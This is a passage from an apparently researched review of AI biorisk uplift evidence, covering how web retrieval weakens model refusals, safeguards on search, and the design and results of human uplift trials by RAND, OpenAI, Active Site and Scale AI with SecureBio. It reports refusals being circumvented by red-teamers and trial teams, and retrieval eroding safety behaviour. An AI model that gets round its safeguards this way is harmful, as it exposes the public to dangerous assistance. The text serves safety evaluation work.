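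This partly conflicts with An and colleagues, who attributed most of the rise to safe documents. Labelling may explain some of the disagreement. They called a document unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so a few of their safe documents may have contained useful answers. The models and questions also differed. On present evidence, a harmful document is much more dangerous than a harmless one, and the effect of a harmless one depends on the model.

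Harmful answers about chemical weapons were among those that increased most when the document contained the answer. The evidence on biological weapons is very limited, since only 5 of the 346 questions concerned them, compared with 20 on chemical weapons.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web, and concluded that refusals decline as access widens. On its two tests of harmful requests, adding any retrieval lowered the refusal rate of all five models, but moving from Wikipedia to the web had no consistent further effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for example, refused 96% of requests on one test without retrieval, 85% with Wikipedia, and 85% or 89% with the web, depending on the software. Telling the models to consider safety before searching and answering usually restored some of the lost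 refusals, but in 6 of the 30 comparisons on these two tests, refusals fell further, by 9 percentage points in one case and by 1 or 2 in the others.

Retrieved documents can also make a model too cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines models that refuse harmless questions because some of the retrieved text is harmful. This could easily affect a vaccine researcher whose search brings up papers on dangerous viruses.

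Comparing a helpful-only model's benchmark scores with and without search can't show whether search weakens refusals, because the model has no refusal training to weaken. Search might therefore make a commercial model more dangerous than the small gains of a helpful-only version suggest. However, most of the refusal studies used small open models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's robustness suggests that the problem is avoidable.

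### Safeguards on the search itself

A developer can intervene when the model writes a query, opens a page or answers. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) focused on the query stage. They found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers. Harmful answers were much more common when one of the agent's queries was unsafe.

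As a remedy, Zhan and colleagues rewarded safe behaviour as well as correct answers during training. Their method penalises unsafe final answers and gives safe ones a larger reward the more helpful they are. It also gives each query a small reward or penalty. This cut harmful answers by about 90% in a model with 7 billion parameters. The model remained about as good at ordinary questions as one they had trained only to be correct.

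For deep research, OpenAI combined safety training with a blocklist, classifiers and filters on the model's output, and monitoring for abuse. It also stopped the model from visiting arbitrary web addresses, mainly to keep malicious pages from tricking it into leaking a user's data. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend also filtering the retrieved text and carefully choosing what goes into a fixed collection.

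Blocking pages is the easiest of these safeguards to get around, because the same paper may be on another site, or the user can open it in a browser and paste the text into the chat. Checks on the answer still apply to pasted text, so they are more dependable than a blocklist. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out all of these checks and connect an unfiltered search tool. Only safeguards in the weights could then restrain the model, and *Deep Ignorance* found none that survived when the model was both retrained and given an abstract.

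Refusals held on OpenAI's long biorisk questions, where the safety-trained versions of deep research scored 0% on the steps needed for physical success. A model built to read the web can evidently still learn to refuse requests for this kind of help.

Other tests of the same model were less reassuring. External testers, whose areas included dangerous advice, got past some of its refusals. On a standard set of attempts to defeat safeguards, deep research avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, compared with 99% for OpenAI's earlier o1 model and 89% for GPT-4o. On risky advice, such as planning an attack, it did about as well as o1. Neither comparison isolates the effect of search, because the models also differed in other ways. To find out whether search weakened the refusals, testers could combine the same attacks with the biorisk questions and run them on the launched version of deep research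 with browsing on and then off.

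## How internet-only control arms are set up

The uplift measured in a trial depends on the rules for the control arm as well as on the model, whereas benchmarks and refusal tests examine only the model. Measured uplift will be too high if the control group has more limited internet access than a real person would, and too low if some of the group secretly use a chatbot.

Four trials with published rules show the range of choices. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise from the summer of 2023 in which teams of three planned a fictional attack. OpenAI ran a 100-person trial of GPT-4 and published it in January 2024. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran with 153 novices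 in 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer.

| Control-arm rule | RAND, 2023 | OpenAI, 2024 | Active Site, 2025 | Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the internet | English-language sources, no dark web, no print | Search engines, databases, articles | Search engines, databases, textbooks, video; forums read-only | Standard web search and other information sources |
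| How AI is kept out | No method described | Disqualification for using any generative AI, including AI search features | Device and network firewalls | A ban, plus Google's "Web" tab to avoid AI Overviews |
| Help from other people | Teammates | Participants worked individually | Messaging, chatrooms and email blocked | No rule stated for novices |
| Compliance checks | Activity logs and debriefs | Proctored sessions; a proctor watched experts' screens | Tracking software and an exit survey | Model calls logged on the study platform |
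| Training in using AI | Two-page introduction for every team | Yes, for everyone | Four hours for everyone | None described |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Up to 5 hours | 39 sessions of 4 hours | Up to 1.5 to 13 hours, depending on the task |

### What counts as the internet

RAND barred every team from using print, the dark web and foreign-language sources, but a model may have learned from books and foreign-language pages during training. Teams with a model could get some of that material indirectly, while the internet-only teams could not. A real attacker could read a textbook, so the ban probably inflates uplift a little.

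Active Site defined internet access in the most detail. It aimed to include what a novice could ordinarily reach, and allowed image search so that participants could identify unfamiliar equipment or reagents. Allowing video seems to have been important, since participants in both arms later named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Excluding video would have handicapped the control group more, because the treatment group could have asked a model instead.

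Researchers also change the comparison between arms when they give participants documents. For the longest task in the Scale AI trial, both arms received the published paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues think this left less room for a model to help, because participants had to interpret a paper rather than find one. If they had given the paper to a random half of each arm, they could have estimated how much of a model's benefit comes from finding the right source.

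Participants with open web access can also find the test questions online. In the same trial, a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. For LAB-Bench, where participants could find very few questions, the researchers asked them not to look at the answers. Copying would tend to shrink uplift, because a person who has the answer key no longer needs a model.

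### Keeping AI out

Banning chatbots used to keep most AI help out of internet-only control arms, but search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. OpenAI's trial barred the control group from using ChatGPT, other companies' models and AI features in search engines, including Google's Search Generative Experience, an early version of these answers.

In the Scale AI trial, control participants used Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI Overview. This is easy to set up, but participants have to remember to use the tab for every search, and anyone who forgets will unintentionally see an AI answer.

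Active Site gave participants laptops and phones and blocked AI Overviews, chatbot websites and other known AI tools on both the devices and the network. Any blocklist can miss AI tools that its makers don't know about, because companies keep adding AI features to ordinary websites. For example, Active Site's list of prohibited tools included Reddit Answers, an AI feature on a discussion site that participants were otherwise free to read.

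RAND's internet-only teams worked for seven weeks, during which free chatbots were available to the public. The main text of the report describes a protected network and activity logs, but no block on public chatbots. Every team also received the introduction to AI assistants, which included advice on getting around refusals. If an internet-only team used a chatbot, the comparison would understate what the models added.

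### Help from other people

Active Site let participants read forums and social media but not post, comment or vote, and it blocked email and messaging. Outside the study, a person with internet access can post a question on a forum or email a scientist. Active Site restricted this because it wanted to simulate a novice learning without outside help, and because replies from a few experts to some participants could have obscured the effect of the model.

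The ban on asking other people for help applied to both arms, but it disadvantaged the control arm more. Participants in the treatment arm who got stuck could ask a model about their specific problem, while those in the control arm had to find an old discussion of a similar one. The measured uplift therefore includes the benefit of being able to ask for help at all. The ban makes the control arm weaker than real internet access for ordinary laboratory work, but it may be fairly realistic for weapons work, since an attacker who asks strangers for help risks exposure.

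RAND's design partly avoids the difficulty because each participant had two teammates. RAND suggested that a team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. An internet-only team could therefore ask its own biologist, which would reduce any advantage other teams got from the model. This setup represents a small group reasonably well but is a poor representation of a novice working alone.

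### Checking compliance

Hidden AI use pulls the two arms together. Suppose a share *c* of the control group secretly uses a model and benefits from it as much as the treatment group does. Then:

Measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

The table applies this to a trial with invented success rates, 10% for people with the internet alone and 30% for people with a model.

| Control participants secretly using AI | Control success rate | Difference | Risk ratio |
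|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 |
| 4 of 76 | 11.1% | 18.9 points | 2.7 |
| 11 of 76 | 12.9% | 17.1 points | 2.3 |
| Half | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |

The middle rows use numbers from Active Site's exit survey. Of its 76 control participants, 65 said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, and two said they had used it occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. The other seven did not answer. Even if those seven had all used AI, and all 11 possible users had benefited fully, a large effect would still have been visible. Hong and colleagues found that leaving out the four who admitted using AI did not change their conclusions.

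The survey could still miss people who didn't want to admit breaking a rule. The firewalls and tracking software covered the study's devices during sessions, but participants went home every day for eight weeks. Active Site prohibited them from studying the tasks at home but had little besides their word to show that they complied.

OpenAI could watch participants more closely because its sessions lasted hours instead of weeks. It confiscated the experts' phones and had a proctor in the room observing their screens, partly to protect a version of GPT-4 without refusals. Only experts received that version, so the students were supervised less closely, even though about half of them used language models every day outside the trial and very few of the experts did.

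Scale AI's platform recorded participants' use of the models it hosted, but it could not detect a chatbot open in another window. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff working in person for hourly pay with no reward for good performance. The argument is plausible, though some people might use a chatbot just to save effort. It also applies less to the 47 participants who did the coding and agent tasks.

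Measured uplift also shrinks when people in the treatment arm don't use the model. A small but significant fraction of OpenAI's participants with access to GPT-4 never used it. OpenAI left the choice to them because a real attacker might also dismiss a useful tool. This makes sense for measuring the effect of having access to a model. A developer worried about a determined attacker who uses the model well would want a higher estimate.

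### Training and effort

Active Site trained all participants before assigning them to an arm, because if only the treatment arm had been trained, researchers could not have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the training. The four-hour course covered prompting, reading documents and guarding against false answers from a model, and some of that advice would help anyone judge a web page. OpenAI also trained both of its arms.

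The training is still unbalanced. Both groups learned to use the treatment group's main tool, which the control group then couldn't use, and none of the four trials describes a matching course in searching the web. The bias may be modest, because most people already know how to use a search engine. But a novice may never have used a database of scientific papers, and giving both arms an hour's instruction in web searching would make the comparison fairer.

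Effort can also differ between arms, since participants know which arm they are in. Those without a model may give up sooner, which inflates the measured uplift. In the RAND exercise, one of the internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario, which none of the other 14 teams did, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. Its score made up a quarter of the control average because there were four internet-only teams.

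Active Site's control group doesn't seem to have become discouraged. Over the study, its members became more convinced that a model would have helped them, but they reported similar levels of effort and frustration to the treatment group. Nearly the same share of each group met the trial's attendance threshold (64 of 76 control participants and 64 of 77 treatment participants).

Scale AI had its ten participants without science backgrounds alternate between the two conditions from one task to the next. This prevents one arm from ending up with more capable people, but a participant who learns a technique from a model may use it in a later control task, which would shrink the measured uplift.

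### How much time people get

A short session may favour the model, which can draft an answer in a minute, while someone using a search engine has to find several pages, read them and decide which to believe. That person might catch up if given a few more hours.

Only 2 of the 100 participants in OpenAI's study failed to finish within the five-hour limit, and the median time was just over three hours. But participants decided when an answer was good enough, typically after 20 to 30 minutes on a task, whereas a committed attacker might keep looking for weeks. The time limit could also put the model group at a disadvantage, because students using the standard GPT-4 spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

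Participants in the Scale AI trial could stop when time ran out or when they judged that they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. Control participants may have stopped earlier because they ran out of search terms, while participants with a model could always try another prompt. If so, part of the measured uplift came from participants with a model working longer. Reporting the average time spent in each arm would help readers judge this.

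The same trial compared novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes per task on the virology, molecular biology and pathogen tests. Any novice who used a model and beat an expert on these tests therefore had more time as well as more help.

Longer trials reduce this problem. RAND allowed up to 240 hours of work per team, and Active Site scheduled 156 hours per person, though participants spent much of that time on laboratory work. Long trials also give the treatment group time to get better at using the model, so they don't necessarily produce lower uplift.

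### AI-written web pages

Firewalls block AI tools but not AI-generated text published online. A control participant may unknowingly read an article drafted by a chatbot or a forum reply copied from one. No trial in the table reports how much such text its control group read.

AI-generated web pages could bias measured uplift in either direction. Good pages give the control group some of the information a model would provide, which improves that group's performance and shrinks the measured uplift. Poor pages waste the time of participants who can't recognise them. Both groups search the same web, but the treatment group can ask a model to check doubtful claims, so poor pages may hurt the control group more and inflate the measured uplift.

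The first effect is probably limited for now, because a published page was written for somebody else's question, and readers can't ask it a follow-up or show it a photograph of a failed experiment. Testers could check the browsing records for pages that went online after chatbots became common, and compare the results of participants who visited them with those of participants who didn't. They could also give the control arm a frozen copy of the web, as El Lahib and colleagues recommend for forecasting tests.

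### Which baseline to use

All four trials compare a model with the web as it was at the time of the trial, without AI tools. Few people are still limited to that kind of web. Someone who searches Google in 2026 will often see an AI answer first, and can also use a free chatbot or download an open-weight model. Whether the control arm should have these tools depends partly on which decision the trial is meant to inform.

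Testers can compare every model with the web as it was before chatbots, as OpenAI's framework does with its 2021 baseline. A fixed baseline makes it easier to notice small gains that add up across models. Suppose that 5% of people succeed at a task without AI and that each of four successive models raises that rate by 3 percentage points. Each model's gain over its predecessor is well below Gupta and colleagues' 10-point minimum, but the fourth model's gain over the original baseline is 12 points.

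A fixed baseline also makes trials easier to compare. In an essay published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the people behind the Active Site trial argues that it helped establish what novices can do in a laboratory, which had been a major point of disagreement, and that a larger effect in a later trial would therefore be easier to interpret.

Nobody can fully recreate the conditions of 2021, because both the web and the people using it have changed. Participants who normally rely on chatbots may be worse at searching than their counterparts were in 2021. If so, a control group without chatbots will be weaker than the framework's intended baseline, and the measured uplift will be too high.

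The alternative is to give the control arm older and open models as well as the web. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' approach to marginal risk. It also fits a release decision, because withholding a new model doesn't take away the ones people already have. But if every developer reasons this way, each can call its own contribution small because of the others' products, however dangerous the models have become together. Testers would also have to decide which older models to include and whether to remove their refusals.

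Policy language often leaves the baseline undefined. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" doesn't by itself specify what the help is in addition to. Gupta and colleagues' "other public tools" could include a free chatbot, although none of their examples is one.

The fixed baseline seems better for a threshold meant to capture how dangerous AI has become overall, since it counts the accumulated effect. The older-model baseline is more informative for a decision about one more release. A trial could include both kinds of control group and report the uplift over each.

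### The missing third arm

Neither baseline isolates search, and none of the four trials had a third arm using the same model with search switched off.

GPT-4 could not browse in OpenAI's trial. RAND's teams used their assigned model through a custom chat interface, and the report does not describe a search tool. Hong and colleagues list the models in the Active Site trial but don't say whether those models could search the web. Browsing is clearest in the Scale AI trial, where the treatment group could use Gemini Deep Research up to once an hour alongside several other models.

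Comparing the Scale AI participants who used Deep Research with those who didn't can't reliably show whether it helped, because participants chose when to use it. If they mostly turned to it on hard questions, it would look useless even if it helped. If the most diligent people used it most, it would look better than it was. Random assignment avoids both problems.

The third group would need the same model, interface and training as the browsing group. Researchers would also have to decide whether its members could paste web pages into the chat. Forbidding this would let them measure the value of retrieved text more generally, but it would impose a restriction that no attacker would face.

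The model should also stay the same throughout. Active Site's participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through the trial, which was realistic but would complicate a comparison meant to isolate one feature. The versions with and without browsing should refuse at similar rates, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of search with the effect of safeguards.

Cost is an obstacle, though perhaps not the largest. According to the essay published by METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, most of the costs were fixed, and skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money. A third arm would still need its own participants and laboratory space. Active Site chose arms of about 75 people to detect a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4%, so an arm of that size could easily miss a small effect of search.

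Researchers could start more cheaply with written questions. They could extend Scale AI's alternating design to three conditions, randomly assigning each participant to use the internet alone, a non-browsing model or a browsing model for each new question. This would let them compare each person's results across conditions. Some learning would still carry over between questions, but it should matter less when the two model conditions differ only in search.

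## Trials on written and computer tasks

If a trial measured overall uplift without a third arm, readers can only infer how search affected its users. Knowing which models could search and which tasks depended on finding information helps with that inference.

The RAND and OpenAI trials, and the one by Scale AI and SecureBio, used written or computer tasks and no laboratory work. So did a trial in Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

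| Trial | Participants | Task | Could the model search? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2023 | 12 teams of three, plus three extra teams | Plan a fictional attack | No search tool described | Plans scored 3.30 out of 9 with a model and 3.52 without |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Five research tasks | No | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant after correction |
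| Meta, 2024 | Teams of two | Six-hour planning tasks | Yes, and it had hundreds of papers preloaded | No significant uplift |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 10 people without science backgrounds, 47 with | Eight biology benchmarks | Yes, through Gemini Deep Research | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |

Access to search doesn't explain the pattern in the table. Meta's participants had a model that could search and showed no measurable gain, while Scale AI's participants gained a lot. Scale AI's participants had newer models, and most of their tasks were questions with fixed answers instead of open-ended plans. Either difference might matter more than search.

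### RAND's planning teams

Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model, identified only as LLM A or LLM B. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility.

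The overall score was the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product). A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0, but one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2. The lower score reflects that an attack fails if its biology doesn't work, even if its logistics are good.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, slightly below the internet-only teams' 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would be common even if the models made no difference. No plan reached the range that RAND labelled satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues estimate that their sample could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting the observed difference of 0.22 would have required a sample ten times as large. The exercise is reasonable evidence that the models of 2023 did not greatly help planners, but it can't rule out a small benefit.

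If we leave out the scenario that one internet-only team spent a page disputing, the gap in favour of the internet-only teams widens, to 3.70 against 3.14, so that team doesn't account for this result.

LLM A refused to answer so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but users had to check its answers, and one team thought the checking might cancel out the benefit. Browsing could have made the checking quicker by giving users a link for each claim, but it wouldn't have reduced the refusals.

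The highest score, 5.24, went to one of the three extra teams, all of which had a model and worked on the same scenario. Its members were skilled at getting around refusals but had no background in biology or operations. Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's biology score mainly to diligent reading of academic papers, not to the model. The overall score is a little high because only four experts marked the plan and they did not hold the round of discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would put the plan in second place.

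This team found what it needed in public papers, and people who see little danger in search can cite this in support. But the other two extra teams, whose members knew little about biology or language models, scored only 2.12 and 1.25. A model that found and read the same papers for them might have closed some of the gap, if they had been able to use what it found.

### GPT-4 without browsing

OpenAI gave each participant five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The markers didn't know which answers came from participants with access to GPT-4. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task, because a real attempt would have failed at that point.

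With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness, which measured whether an answer included the necessary details, rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. The completeness scores may overstate the benefit of GPT-4, since it writes long answers while people using a search engine don't always write down every detail they find. On nearly every task, more participants also scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy with GPT-4.

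None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. In 20 tests, for example, about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect, so the correction lowers the threshold for each test to 0.25%. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

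Peppin and colleagues list this trial as finding "no statistically significant uplift", which is accurate but easy to misread as no uplift. OpenAI described the uplift as mild and argued that missing a real effect could be much worse than a false alarm in tests of dangerous capabilities. That is a good reason not to rely heavily on a strict correction, but singling out total accuracy after seeing the results would be cherry-picking. GPT-4 probably helped the experts a little, and the trial was too small to tell how much.

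Only the experts had the version without refusal training, so their larger gain doesn't show that models help experts more than students. An automated check found refusals in about 1% of the experts' conversations and about 10% of the students'.

GPT-4 couldn't browse, so none of the gain came from the model's own searches. Participants with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question than those without it, and a few opened none. They apparently used the model partly as a replacement for search, but it didn't save them time.

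Some users with a non-browsing model stop searching for themselves and rely on what the model learned in training, which weakens the objection that they can always search on their own. The experts' version of GPT-4 sometimes cited sources that didn't exist, which a participant would discover only by trying to open them. A browsing model could have tried to open the sources before citing them.

### Trials run by other developers

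Meta's trial comes closest to testing retrieval with human users. Pairs of people had six hours for a planning task. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the model they used could search the web, read PDF files and draw on hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had preloaded. Meta found no significant uplift.

If a browsing model's total uplift is close to zero, its uplift without browsing and the effect of search for the user are either both small or cancel out. The first seems more likely, though a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the total was close to zero. Llama 3 is also much weaker than current models, and a weak model may choose the wrong paper from good search results or misread the right one. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of search in a model that is good at research.

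Anthropic reported more worrying results from its own trials in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They don't mention whether the participants' version of Claude could search. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for using samples as small as 8 to 10 people, which can detect only very large effects.

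The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection AI's first open-weight model, also includes a human uplift study. Based on all its evidence, Reflection judged Beam's contribution immaterial compared with that of existing open-weight models. Because the baseline is other models, this conclusion could be true even if Beam gave novices a large advantage over the internet alone.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

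The trial by Zhang and colleagues produced the largest uplift in the table and is also the most informative about search. Its ten participants without science backgrounds had mostly studied subjects such as English, communications and film. Over two months, they worked through questions from six benchmarks. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, and each typically did one coding or agent task. All of them counted as biology novices, but some had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most novices would.

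People in the treatment arm could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They outscored the internet-only group on seven of the eight benchmarks. The table gives the results for which the paper states both groups' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark or task | Time limit | Internet only | With models | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
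| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5 hours | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 5 hours | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| ABC-Bench, dual-use task | 5 hours | 0 | 0 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

Novices with models also beat experts who had internet access but no models on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the experts had less time per question. The exception was a test of basic molecular biology techniques, on which the experts scored 0.325 and the novices 0.253.

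These results are much stronger than those of the earlier trials, but most of them depend on the same ten people. Each person answered many questions under both conditions, so the comparison is fairly precise for those ten, though another ten novices might have benefited more or less.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of treatment participants gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. They infer this from participants' written comments, which may not mention every refusal. Many questions were also about ordinary laboratory practice, so the finding is weak evidence about how the models would respond to openly malicious requests.

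Participants in the treatment arm used Gemini Deep Research for 37.5% of tasks, but it is unlikely to explain the whole uplift. If it did, accuracy would have been about 5% on tasks done without it, as in the control group, and would have had to average about 37% on tasks done with it for the overall figure to reach 17%. Models answering alone from a single prompt also often outscored the people using them, so they could evidently contribute a lot from what they had learned in training.

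### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues summarise their result by saying that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. But accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is an increase of about 3.5 times. The discrepancy arises because 4.16 is an odds ratio:

- At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053.
- Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219.
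- Converting back gives an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219 = 18%.

The last figure is slightly above the paper's because its 5% is approximate. A starting accuracy of 4.8% would give 17.3%.

The exaggeration is modest here but would be larger for some individual benchmarks. The paper describes the score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test as nearly four times higher, which is the ordinary ratio of 0.413 to 0.104. The odds ratio for the same scores is about 6.1. The paper's two "four times" figures are therefore different measures.

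The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without models is 5%, accuracy with models would be between 12% and 27%, a gain of 7 to 22 percentage points. The central estimate would exceed the 10-point minimum that Gupta and colleagues proposed for material uplift, but the lower end would not.

### The task where everyone had the paper

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which models gave no advantage. It is a six-part design problem preceded by two hours of reading. People with the internet alone scored slightly higher than people with models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

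Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the published paper that both groups received, which made a literature search unnecessary. One internet-only participant similarly wrote in their notes that a model seemed less necessary for this task than for others because there was no information to retrieve.

If this explanation is right, finding the source is a large part of what models contribute to such tasks. A browsing model would probably have found it, since models given the same problem with web access but without the paper consistently found appropriate literature. Search could then help a novice much more than the gains of a few points on biology benchmarks suggest.

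People with models scored more than five times as high on the search-resistant VCT as people with the internet alone, so models must also help in ways other than finding sources.

The null result on Long-Form Virology may also be due to the small sample, since only 15 people attempted the task and a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. People with models did better on one of the six parts and worse on three, but these differences may be little more than chance.

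Refusals could have limited the treatment group's performance. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models on the problem without human help, two of them refused most or all of it. The treatment group's models also didn't automatically receive the paper, so a participant who didn't share it might have got advice based on a different source. Either problem could have hidden a benefit from using a model.

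The researchers also accidentally left out a section of the instructions for the final part. That section covered three of the part's ten marking criteria, so they scored participants on the other seven. Both groups got the same incomplete instructions, so the omission mainly affects comparisons between the participants and the models working alone.

The type of participant is a less convincing explanation, because the same cohort of programmers took ABC-Bench, where models raised the fragment-design score from 0.167 to 0.778. But that task also differed in subject and length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving participants the paper.

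### Finding information or correcting mistakes

After each task, treatment participants chose the most useful kind of help they had received. Explanations of concepts were the most common choice, at 35% of responses, followed by information retrieval at 25%. Error detection accounted for only 12%.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that correcting mistakes mattered more than participants realised. They used language models to label participants' written notes, with the trial arm hidden. After statistical adjustment, the share of responses that included the correction of a major error was 37 percentage points higher with a model than without one, and the share that listed sources was 16 points higher. They found no significant difference in how often participants did independent research or explained things in their own words. They conclude that error correction, and to a lesser extent consulting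 sources, may explain the uplift better than explanation or information gathering.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The confidence interval for error correction runs from 6 to 67 points, and a rise in corrections doesn't show that the corrections raised scores. The finding about sources also depends heavily on the adjustment. In the raw figures, the difference is in the opposite direction, with 91% of control participants and 78% of treatment participants listing sources at least once. However, Zhang and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare the arms.

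The distinction is also less clear for a browsing model, which can correct a mistake by looking something up. If the student with the smeared spinach pigments blames her solvent, a model might open two pages and tell her she put too much extract on the plate. She would probably call that finding information, while someone labelling her notes might count it as correcting a major error.

On most benchmarks, the scores of people with models improved as they worked, while the internet-only group's scores hardly changed. More time with a search engine did not seem to help those novices much. This counts against the idea that they only needed more time to find the answers, at least on these benchmarks, several of which had questions that were hard to answer by searching.

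However, models didn't make novices good at recognising correct answers. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with models averaged about 0.45 and those without about 0.35. People who felt certain were wrong more often than not, even when they could compare several models and check answers on the web.

### An advantage that may have come from search

On Humanity's Last Exam, people with models scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and models work particularly well together on open-ended questions, but search could also explain the difference. The participants could use the web and Deep Research, whereas the paper describes the models answering the question sets from a single prompt and mentions no search tool for them. In tests by Han and colleagues, search roughly tripled one agent's score on the same benchmark.

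The leaked questions from this benchmark may also have contributed. Data collection ended early, leaving only 18 questions. A score of 0.278 corresponds to five correct answers out of 18, and 0.211 to just under four, so the apparent benefit of combining people and models is about one question. Running the same models on those 18 questions, with search on and the leaked pages blocked, would be an easy way to test whether the people had added anything.

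## Trials in a physical laboratory

Someone who can answer a written virology problem may still be unable to do the experiment. Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025 by giving 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, half with the internet alone and half with AI models as well. Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% of the people with models and 6.6% of the others completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that was not significant.

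### What the novices had to do

About four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic code. Hong and colleagues used low-risk materials throughout, including a virus that causes no disease and can't replicate by itself.

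Participants received a goal for each task but no method. They had to find a protocol, work out what the equipment did, and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

An attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified the DNA assembly, and let people attempt the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It also gave the treatment arm models without safety classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous answers. The completion rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a novice could make a dangerous virus from scratch. The trial gives better evidence of the difference between the two arms.

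### Results by task

The table combines the success rates from Active Site's summary with the risk ratios from the paper. A ratio above 1 means that people with models succeeded more often.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
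| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |

The P values are from one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit from models. The 0.759 in the last row means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. The 0.059 for cell culture is just above the usual 5% threshold, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several tasks.

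Other results make it more plausible that models helped somewhat with cell culture. Among the 128 people who met the attendance threshold, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). In the full sample, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average (interval one to eleven days). Among those who succeeded, people with models needed a median of three attempts, compared with four for people without.

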